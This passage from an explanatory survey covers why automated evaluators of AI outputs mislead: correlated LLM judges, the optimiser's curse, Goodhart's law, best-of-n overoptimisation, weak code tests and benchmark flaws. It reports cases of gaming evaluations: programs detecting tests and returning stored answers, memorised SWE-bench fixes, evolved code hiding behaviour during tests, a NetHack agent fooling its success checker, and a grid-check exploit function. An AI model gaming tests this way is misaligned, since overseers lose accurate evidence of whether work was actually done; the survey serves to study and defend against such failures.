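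Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among a different set of ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more shared errors among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying design. A user who picks the best available models as judges is therefore likely to pick ones that make the same errors. Adding a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialised "decision models" and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

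Majority voting can even make accepted answers less reliable. It amplifies whatever most judges already think, so it raises the acceptance of any answer that most judges accept, right or wrong. Iyengar shows that reliability falls whenever f, the acceptance rate for wrong answers, grows by a larger factor than t, the rate for right answers. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such calls raised t from 93.1% to 95.5% and f from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the success rate barely changed. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the vote cut f by a quarter and raised t by 7%, which added 4.8 percentage points to the success rate with 64 samples per question.

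Giving better judges more weight sometimes helps. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines many weak evaluators and needs very few answers of known correctness. It estimates each evaluator's accuracy mainly from how often the evaluators agree, assuming that their errors are independent. Across reasoning and mathematics tasks, Weaver beat majority voting among the generator's own answers by 13.5%. But if two evaluators make the same mistakes, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. Iyengar used Weaver's scores to choose the top-scoring answers to the two sets of questions above. This gave 86–93% on the mathematics, well above the judges' 81%, but only about 43% on the science questions, below the 46–49% from a single judge.

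Other attempts to correct for shared errors have had mixed results. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports that a panel of three judges beat majority voting when it gave less weight to judges whose errors depended on those of other models. For Kohli's panel, established weighting methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when they could use the right answers. Changing the type of review may do more. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews of different types found 56.7% of the errors planted in code and documents, more than two reviews of the same type. That pairing was among the better ones available in the data, so the advantage may be smaller in general.

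Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the overlap on a small set of examples with known answers before relying on it. When two evaluators must both approve a candidate, the relevant number is the share of the first evaluator's false acceptances that the second rejects.

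## Why does picking the highest score favour overrated candidates?

A score is an imperfect estimate of how good a candidate is. When a program keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates, one that the evaluator overrated is more likely to win than an equally good one it rated correctly. The winner is therefore usually worse than its score suggests, even if the evaluator is right on average.

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose three candidates all have a true value of zero, and their scores have normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The effect weakens as the true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected numbers in the paper, but this pattern still held. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time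 Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n sampling to an auction, where the highest bid tends to overestimate the item's worth.

### Value and error in the top score

A candidate's score is the sum of its true value, V, and an error, X. If V and X are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score among 1,000 candidates averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Because V and X have the same distribution, each accounts for half of this on average, so the winner's true value averages only about 2.3.

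For other spreads, the share of the top score that is true value equals

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this for normal errors. With 1,000 candidates and true values of standard deviation 1, the averages are:

| Standard deviation of the error | Top score | True value of the winner | Error of the winner |
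|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

The least accurate evaluator gives the most impressive top score and the worst winner.

In all three rows, the selected candidate is still better on average than an unselected one, whose average value is 0. Adding more candidates also helps, but slowly. The expected maximum of n standard normal draws is at most √(2 ln n), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-n. With equal spreads, going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the winner's expected true value only from 2.3 to 3.4.

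A user who knows the spreads can correct for the curse by multiplying each score by the share above. If all candidates have errors of the same spread, this changes their expected true values but not their ranking. If some scores are noisier than others, the ranking can change. A candidate with a score of 4 and an error variance of 3 has an expected true value of 1, while one with a score of 3 and an error variance of 1 has an expected true value of 1.5, so the lower-scoring candidate is the better choice.

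### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but less so under a heavy-tailed one, where the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Consider how a candidate might reach a score of 10. If value and error are both standard normal, a value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10. Now suppose that the value is still normal but the probability density of large errors falls only as 1/x³. A value of 0 with an error of 10 is then more than 30,000 times as likely as the even split. The expected true value at each score changes accordingly:

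| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | about 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | about 0.03 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, a higher score at the top of the range indicates lower value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives this negative correlation for errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

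Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They assume that value and error are independent and that the average value is finite. The error must also be heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than the one above, and its tail must be sufficiently heavier than the value's. Under these assumptions, if a search keeps only candidates that score above a threshold, their expected true value falls back to that of an unselected candidate as the threshold rises without limit. If the error's tail is light enough and true values have no upper limit, the expected value instead grows without limit.

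To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are language models trained to score answers. On 16,000 answers from a chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. This is only mildly reassuring, because the theorem requires the errors to be independent of the value, and they probably are not. Scoring programs can behave differently from reward models, because a bug may add an enormous amount to a few candidates' scores.

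### Goodhart's law

These effects are cases of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind it, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had set out in 2018:

| Variety | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the winner is partly lucky | A basketball team picks players by height alone |
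| Extremal | The relation between measure and goal changes at extreme values | Longer answers are better up to a point, but the scorer goes on rewarding length |
| Causal | The measure and the goal have a common cause, so raising the measure does not raise the goal | Informative answers tend to be long, and padding makes an answer long without making it informative |
| Adversarial | Someone, or the candidate itself, manipulates the measure | A program detects that it is being tested and returns stored answers |

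The optimiser's curse is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* calls this form the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Catastrophic Goodhart also starts with a true value plus independent noise, but in that case the correction would only show that the top candidates are no better than average.

### Measuring the strength of selection

Researchers compare amounts of selection using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, each answer has a ratio between the probability that best-of-n returns it and the probability that the generator produces it. The divergence is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the answers that best-of-n returns.

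The formula follows from ranking the generator's answers by score, with u running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The winner of n samples has density nuⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 must all fall below it. Averaging ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the winners gives

K = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Its derivation assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that, in general, the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if the generator always gives the same answer, the true divergence is zero for every n.

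*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if the answers' true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a selection method with divergence K can raise the average true value by at most σ√(2K). For best-of-n with n = 1,000, a perfect scorer raises it by 3.24σ, close to the limit of 3.44σ.

The amount of data used to train a scorer is a second limit on the gain. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, in which a judge says which of two answers is better. If M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), however many candidates the search draws. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues trained scorers on data sets across that range and found that the best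 achievable gain grew about this slowly. For the smallest scorer, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%, so this scorer's results hardly distinguish between the first two.

### The rise and fall of true quality

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when best-of-n relies on a learned scorer. Human judgements were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true quality of each answer. They used this model to label pairs of answers and trained smaller scorers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected the answers that the small scorers rated highest and scored them with the large model.

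As n grew, the winners' true quality first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the divergence K, the gain over a single sample fitted the curve

gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the scorer. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger scorers had smaller values of β, so they could withstand more selection. Scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped at all.

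The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where K is four times as large. K grows with the logarithm of n, so the gain declines slowly as n increases. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at about 150 samples, is still two thirds of its peak at 60,000, and reaches zero at about 24 million.

Regressional Goodhart with normal errors cannot explain a fall in true quality, because a constant share of any gain in score is true quality, which therefore keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection picks answers unlike those in the scorer's training data. Their experiment treated the large model as correct by definition, so it leaves out the error that can arise in real use when labels differ from what people want.

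### When does best-of-n get worse?

For problems with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* explains the fall as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With few samples, the group with the higher average score tends to win. With many samples, the group with the wider spread wins, because its best score grows faster. If both groups have normal scores, and right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers the wider spread, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

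n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²),

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1:

| Standard deviation of wrong answers' scores | Approximate turning point n* |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 1.3 | 260 |
| 1.5 | 7 |

A small difference in spread therefore determines whether the problem appears almost immediately or never. The paper tested the theory on 2,878 problem-generator pairs, with 10,000 answers for each. Right answers scored higher on average, but with most of the reward models tested, the scores of wrong answers often had a wider spread.

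Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the scorer's average accuracy to bound its error on the selected answers. Best-of-n returns any particular answer at most n times as often as the generator produces it. If the scorer's mean squared error on the generator's answers is ε², its mean squared error on the selected answers is therefore at most nε², and its average error at most ε√n. A scorer with ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 looks accurate, but with 100 samples the winner's score could be off by 0.5 on average. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss grows at about this rate.

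They also show that best-of-n is close to the best possible method when the user chooses a suitable n and the generator produces every answer an ideal generator would give, at no less than some fixed fraction of the ideal frequency. If the generator meets this condition only on average, best-of-n can fall short by an amount proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best method's shortfall is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001. These are worst cases, and a scorer whose errors are spread evenly over good and bad answers will do better.

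True quality can rise and fall several times as n grows, which makes n harder to choose. Best-of-n draws mostly from the top 1/n of the score range, so this can happen if good and bad answers alternate there. Suppose that the only good answers are those between the top 10% and the top 1%, and those between the top 0.1% and the top 0.01%. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 56% of the time with 10 samples, 45% with 100, 54% with 1,000 and 37% with 10,000. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once, but they state it for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. A single turn is a reasonable expectation only where quality has a simple relation to the score, for example if it rises up to some score and falls after that.

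The shape of the score distribution may offer a warning. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, conclude that taking the top score works well if high scores are rare, and that a user should be more cautious if many answers score close to the maximum. (They call the second case "heavy-tailed", which is a different meaning from the one above, since their scores have an upper limit.)

### Fitting a fixed test set

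Many evaluators score a candidate by running it on a fixed set of test cases. Even if every test is correct, the set is only a sample of the situations that matter, and some candidates do better on the sample than they would on the rest. For k candidates chosen before anyone sees a score, the largest gap between a candidate's performance on the tests and its performance overall grows only as √(ln k / m), where m is the number of tests. The gap can grow much faster if earlier scores influence which candidates come next.

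Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on machine learning competitions. Contestants predict hidden yes-or-no labels, and a public leaderboard shows what share they got right on part of the data. The attacker knows nothing about the labels and proceeds as follows:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Discard every list that scores below 50%.
3. For each label, take the majority vote of the remaining lists, and submit the result.

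Each remaining list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds these small advantages together. With 4,000 labels behind the leaderboard, the expected scores are:

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Accuracy of either on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81% | 50% |

The best single list is subject to the ordinary optimiser's curse. The vote does far better on the leaderboard because it uses all the scores, and its error grows as √(k/m).

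Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a fixed margin. Otherwise it repeats that previous best. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by that margin only a limited number of times, so the contestant learns little about the hidden labels. The error then grows at most as the cube root of ln(km)/m. The protection is incomplete because the Ladder still reveals the best score so far, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that uses this.

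An evolutionary search has the kind of access that the Ladder is meant to restrict. It receives an exact score for every candidate, often for thousands or millions of them, and uses small differences in score to choose which to develop and combine. The results can overfit the tests even if nobody intends an attack. With 1,000 tests and 1,000 evaluations, the worst-case formula √(k/m) already gives no useful limit on the error.

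Actual searches probably do much better than the worst case. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a real competition with 1,785 scored submissions. They suggest that people who use the leaderboard only to check for clear improvements are in effect already following the Ladder's rule. Short programs have little room to store the answers to particular tests, so FunSearch's preference for short code may offer some protection against overfitting.

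Picking the highest score doesn't favour overrated candidates if the score covers everything that matters. The size of a cap set is a property of the set itself, so a candidate can't score well by fitting a sample of test cases. The Kakeya programs were more likely to be overrated because they were scored on a limited selection of primes. Adding more primes, or more test cases in general, reduces this kind of error. It does not help if the scorer overrates long answers, because the scorer will make the same mistake on every new case.

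## Why can a program pass its tests and still be wrong?

A software test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try, so a set of tests only samples what a program does. Suppose a function should report whether a year is a leap year. Leap years are divisible by 4, but a year divisible by 100 counts only if it is also divisible by 400. Here is how a candidate does if it only checks for divisibility by 4:

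| Year tested | Correct answer | Candidate's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | leap year | leap year |
| 2023 | not a leap year | not a leap year |
| 2000 | leap year | leap year |
| 1900 | not a leap year | leap year |

The first three tests look reasonable, and one even covers the turn of a century. The candidate passes all three but fails the fourth.

Passing the first three tests puts no limit on a program's errors on other years. A program that stored those three answers and called all other years leap years would also pass, and it would be wrong about three quarters of the time. But if a program gets 100 randomly chosen years right, its author can be 95% confident that it is wrong on no more than about 3% of years. The leap year candidate is well within that limit, because it is wrong on only three years in every 400, and 100 random tests would miss its fault 47% of the time. The limit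 also applies only if someone chose the program before testing it, whereas a search keeps a program because it passed.

### Automated program repair

Researchers who tried to repair software automatically encountered this problem before language models could write useful code. Their systems changed a faulty program until it passed a set of tests, at least one of which the original had failed. The best known was GenProg, which used evolutionary search and reportedly fixed 55 of 105 faults in large, widely used programs.

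Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, went back over the patches (changes to the code) from GenProg and two similar systems:

| System | Patches examined | Passed their own tests | Correct | Passing patches equivalent to a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
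| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Most of the patches had not passed their tests, but faulty testing software counted them as passing. Nearly all the test scripts for libtiff, an image library, checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and ignored its output. The test script for PHP, a programming language, ran on the patched copy of PHP, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

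Most of the patches that did pass were wrong for a different reason. Typically, one test triggered the fault and no other test used the same feature, so the system could pass by deleting the feature. In gzip, a compression program, this left users unable to decompress ordinary files. In libtiff, the patches removed a faulty safety check and reopened a security hole. To demonstrate this, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the 105 faults and correct patches for three, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for two.

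When rerun with repaired scripts and new tests that exposed its earlier wrong patches, GenProg produced 13 new patches, all wrong. With two more tests, it produced none. The stronger tests rejected the wrong patches, but GenProg probably could not generate correct ones for most of these faults.

Widening the range of patches a system can generate can lead it to find fewer correct repairs, because it may accept a wrong patch that passes the tests before it reaches a right one. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of two later systems in which this sometimes happened. In that study, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude.

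### How many accepted programs are wrong?

DeepMind's AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, needed reliable tests, but contest websites publish only some of theirs. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) picked 50 problems for which one of their models had written a passing program, and read one such program for each. Of the programs that passed the published tests, 62% were wrong. The figure was 60% for APPS, an older set of problems, and 30% for HumanEval.

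They then generated more tests by making small changes to existing inputs, such as raising a number or swapping two letters. They ran 30 correct programs on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They dropped problems that still had too few tests. The average rose from 12 tests per problem to 204, and the share of wrong programs fell to 4%. This was two programs out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be as high as 14%. Another 42% of the programs gave right answers but were too slow for the contest's limits.

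The 4% figure describes the accepted programs, so it depends on the generator as well as the tests. *CodeContests-O* (2026) evaluated the tests themselves and found that those in CodeContests, AlphaCode's dataset, accepted about 18% of wrong programs.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, did similar work on HumanEval's 164 tasks. They showed ChatGPT the reference solution to each task, meaning a program that its authors believed correct, and asked for difficult inputs. This gave about 30 inputs per task. A program then altered these repeatedly, for example by removing or repeating items in a list, and the reference solution supplied the expected outputs. The resulting set, HumanEval+, has 764 tests per task on average, compared with 9.6 before. (The Princeton researchers used it to find the false acceptances that limit resampling.)

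HumanEval+ exposed an error in one ChatGPT program that was supposed to return the elements two lists share, in ascending order. The program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which does not preserve order in Python. With the short lists in the original tests, the elements happened to come out sorted anyway.

GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it. Liu and colleagues also looked for smaller sets of tests that would catch the same errors:

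| Tests used to score GPT-4 | Tests per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Original plus tests chosen to run every branch of the reference code | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Original plus tests chosen because they had caught other models' errors | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All of HumanEval+ | 764 | 76.2% |

About four well-chosen tests per task therefore caught most of the faulty programs that 750 tests caught. Running every branch of the code helped much less, because a test can run a faulty line without triggering the fault. The same project also made MBPP+ from MBPP, the other set of short tasks. It kept 399 hand-checked problems and raised the average number of tests per problem from 3.1 to 108.5, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*.

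Adding tests can also make an evaluator reject correct programs. Contest problems guarantee certain properties of the input, for instance that a network contains no loops, and a random change to the input may violate them. A correct program can then crash or give a different answer from the reference. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *CodeContests+* that such invalid tests were a main cause of wrong verdicts in CodeContests. They had one language model write a program that generates tests and another write a program that checks whether each input is valid. Experts also write incorrect tests, and the 2007 world finals of the main university programming contest included one.

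*CodeContests-O* reports that its improved tests accept 89.4% of correct programs and 9.1% of incorrect ones. Passing them therefore multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 10, which is useful but far from a guarantee. *AetherCode* (2025) reports that its tests gave no wrong verdicts on its collection of programs after experts added to the generated tests. However, new programs may contain errors that don't appear in that collection.

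### SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench (2023) uses real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system receives the code and a description of the problem, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. Those tests come from the developers' original fix. Some fail until the problem is fixed, and others check that the rest of the software still works. In 2024, engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 without major flaws as SWE-bench Verified.

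The developers wrote these tests to confirm their own fix, so the tests can be too weak or too strict for other fixes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports wrong patches among those that passed all the developers' tests. In 36.4% of the clearly wrong ones, the cause was a faulty additional change. The method in *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests for affected code that the existing tests never run. It then generates plausible but wrong patches and adds tests that reject them. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) report in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that these stronger tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the 30 best systems on SWE-bench Verified.

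OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description doesn't mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", so a correct patch that uses another name fails immediately. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered features beyond those described. One description mentions a single fault in a function, but the developers had fixed three at once, and the tests check all three.

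A model can still pass such tests if it has memorized the original fix. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce fixes or task descriptions for some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included the name of a required parameter, memorized from the software's release notes.

Besides slowing a search down, false rejections therefore favour patches that resemble the original, including memorised ones, over equally good patches that differ from it. With any evaluator that accepts some wrong answers, false rejections also raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

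OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests or unclear descriptions, and others have tests too weak to catch incomplete work. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Solving every sound task and no broken ones would give a score of about 70%, so if that estimate is right, the best model passed at least a third or so of the broken tasks, through weak tests, lucky guesses or memorized solutions.

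Aggarwal and Hu had two language models look for over-strict tests, and counted a task only if both models flagged it. This method flagged 89% of the tasks whose tests human reviewers had called over-strict, and 4% of the tasks known to be fine. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. On average, the 30 best systems on Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

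The researchers then had a language model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. That figure overstates how many were right, because looser tests also let wrong patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Even so, the flagged tests probably distort comparisons between systems. If all the newly passing patches counted as correct, 28 of the 30 systems would change rank.

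Epoch AI once estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed". Some alternatives look better. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model, with human review, to judge the quality of the tests in three benchmarks. It kept 461 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, compared with 278 of 300 in SWE-bench Multilingual and 110 of 113 in DeepSWE.

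### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

A patch can pass its tests and still be unwelcome. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had previously accepted, and approved 68% of them. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

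After adjusting for the 68%, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed. Some of these did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so the result does not mean that half of the passing patches were wrong. Unlike human contributors, the models had no chance to respond to criticism. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

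METR also had the maintainers look at 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. They found a valid patch for only one task. Rates of false rejection were higher in the other audits, perhaps because OpenAI examined only tasks that were hard for o3, and because a maintainer may reject a working patch for its style. The sample is also small, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

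### Stronger checks

The easiest way to test more behaviour is fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. The repeated alterations used to build HumanEval+ are an example. Fuzzing finds common faults quickly, but it can miss faults that appear only under special conditions. For example, some contest programs compare long texts using a short number computed from each, called a hash. These programs fail if two different texts have the same hash, which almost never happens with random inputs.

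*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead aims each test at a particular program. A language model reads the candidate, predicts where it might fail and tries small inputs to confirm the prediction. It then writes code that produces a full-sized test. For programs that use hashes, the system can calculate two texts with the same hash. Targeting tests in this way takes more computing for every candidate. For fewer than 5% of problems, a person also had to write or repair the programs that check inputs and outputs.

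All these methods need to know the right output, which usually comes from a reference program. Someone who wants a faster version of existing software can use that software as the reference. But the reference may be wrong. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One, meant to recognise valid dates, rejected the 31st of every month because it lacked a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests revealed this. Output that differs from the reference's may also be harmless, for example on inputs that the task doesn't mention. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend having a reviewer judge the differences.

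Equivalence checking proves that two programs give the same output on every input. This is easy for leap years. The calendar rule repeats every 400 years, and so does the output of any program that uses only the remainders after dividing the year by 4, 100 and 400, so comparing outputs for 400 consecutive years is enough. Most functions have too many possible inputs to try them all. A function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸, and checking a billion per second would take around 10²² years. The proof then has to come from analysing the code, and no algorithm can do that for every pair of programs. Even a successful proof shows only that a program matches the reference, including any faults the reference has. A program equivalent to HumanEval's original date checker would also reject 31 December.

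## How does a search come to exploit errors in its evaluator?

A candidate can pass a faulty evaluator by accident, as the leap year program did when its tests left out 1900. Long searches make such accidents likely, and an evolutionary search then copies the candidates that passed this way. A candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator, without doing the task, is called an exploit.

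### From a rare accident to most of the population

Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit. A person who reads 100 candidates has a 99% chance of seeing none. A search that draws 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one, by the same formula as for finding a good candidate. The difficulty of the task limits how high other candidates can score, but it often doesn't limit an exploit's score. If an exploit gets the highest score, best-of-n returns it.

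In an evolutionary search the exploit also becomes a parent. Its descendants usually inherit the flaw, because the generator changes only part of the program each time. As a simple model, suppose the search is five times as likely to pick an exploit as a parent as it is to pick an honest program, and nine in ten children of an exploit are exploits too. If exploits make up a share x of one generation, their share of the next is

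0.9 × 5x / (5x + 1 − x).

Starting from one program in a thousand, the share grows as follows:

| Generation | Share of exploits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 28% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 6 | 79% |

It levels off at 87.5%. With independent samples it would have stayed at 0.1%.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of spread in the logs of real searches (*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*). In the worst run on a scheduling task, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates received the score that exploit produced.

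A generator can exploit an evaluator's errors without understanding the evaluator, though language models can also cheat knowingly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, describes a case from 2002 in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The score rewarded a circuit for producing any measurable signal, for a frequency near 25,000 cycles per second and for a steady rhythm, but the test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds. One circuit scored almost perfectly without oscillating steadily. It used the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers, which stayed stable long enough to pass the test.

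In a 2001 experiment, researchers tried to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. They tested each mutant separately and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying during the test. Selection alone can produce this, since a fast mutant survives only if it happens to be slow when tested.

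A flaw may also go unnoticed until a stronger search finds it. Dharna and colleagues describe a task in the game NetHack in which an AI player has to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down in a dungeon. One system's reported success rate was 40%, higher than any before it. Its player had stayed on the first level and eaten a mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster change its appearance at random. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the program that checked for success counted the task as complete. Earlier systems had not found this flaw, perhaps because they explored less of the game.

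### Conditions checked at a finite number of points

Some flaws are easy to predict. Like the tests of Kakeya constructions on selected primes, many evaluators check a mathematical condition at only some of the points where it has to hold. Suppose the task is to find a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the lowest possible average. The best honest answer is zero everywhere. The evaluator checks that f is not negative at the points 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1, and a candidate proposes

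f(x) = −sin²(πNx).

At a grid point x = k/N, this is −sin²(πk), which is zero, so the candidate passes. Halfway between two grid points it is −1. For N = 4, the values at the start of the interval are:

| x | On the grid? | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0 |
| 0.125 | no | −1 |
| 0.25 | yes | 0 |
| 0.375 | no | −1 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0 |

The average of f is −1/2, which is a better score than any valid answer can get. The function 1,000f also passes and has an average of −500, so the exploit's score has no limit.

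Doubling the number of grid points catches this function, but −sin²(2πNx) passes the finer test. Random test points would catch both functions, since both are negative almost everywhere. However, 1,000 random points would miss a single deep dip one millionth of the interval wide 99.9% of the time.

A reliable check needs a limit on how much the function can change between the grid points. If its slope is never steeper than L, f cannot fall by more than L/(2N) between a grid point and the nearest midpoint. An evaluator that requires f to be at least L/(2N) at every grid point therefore proves that f is never negative. The slope of −sin²(πNx) reaches πN, so this rule would require values of at least π/2 on the grid. The candidate would fail because it is zero at those points.

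Rounding causes similar trouble. Computers usually store about 16 significant digits, so a program that adds 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracts 10¹⁶ gets 0. If the 1 represents a penalty or a violated condition, a candidate with large enough numbers can make it disappear.

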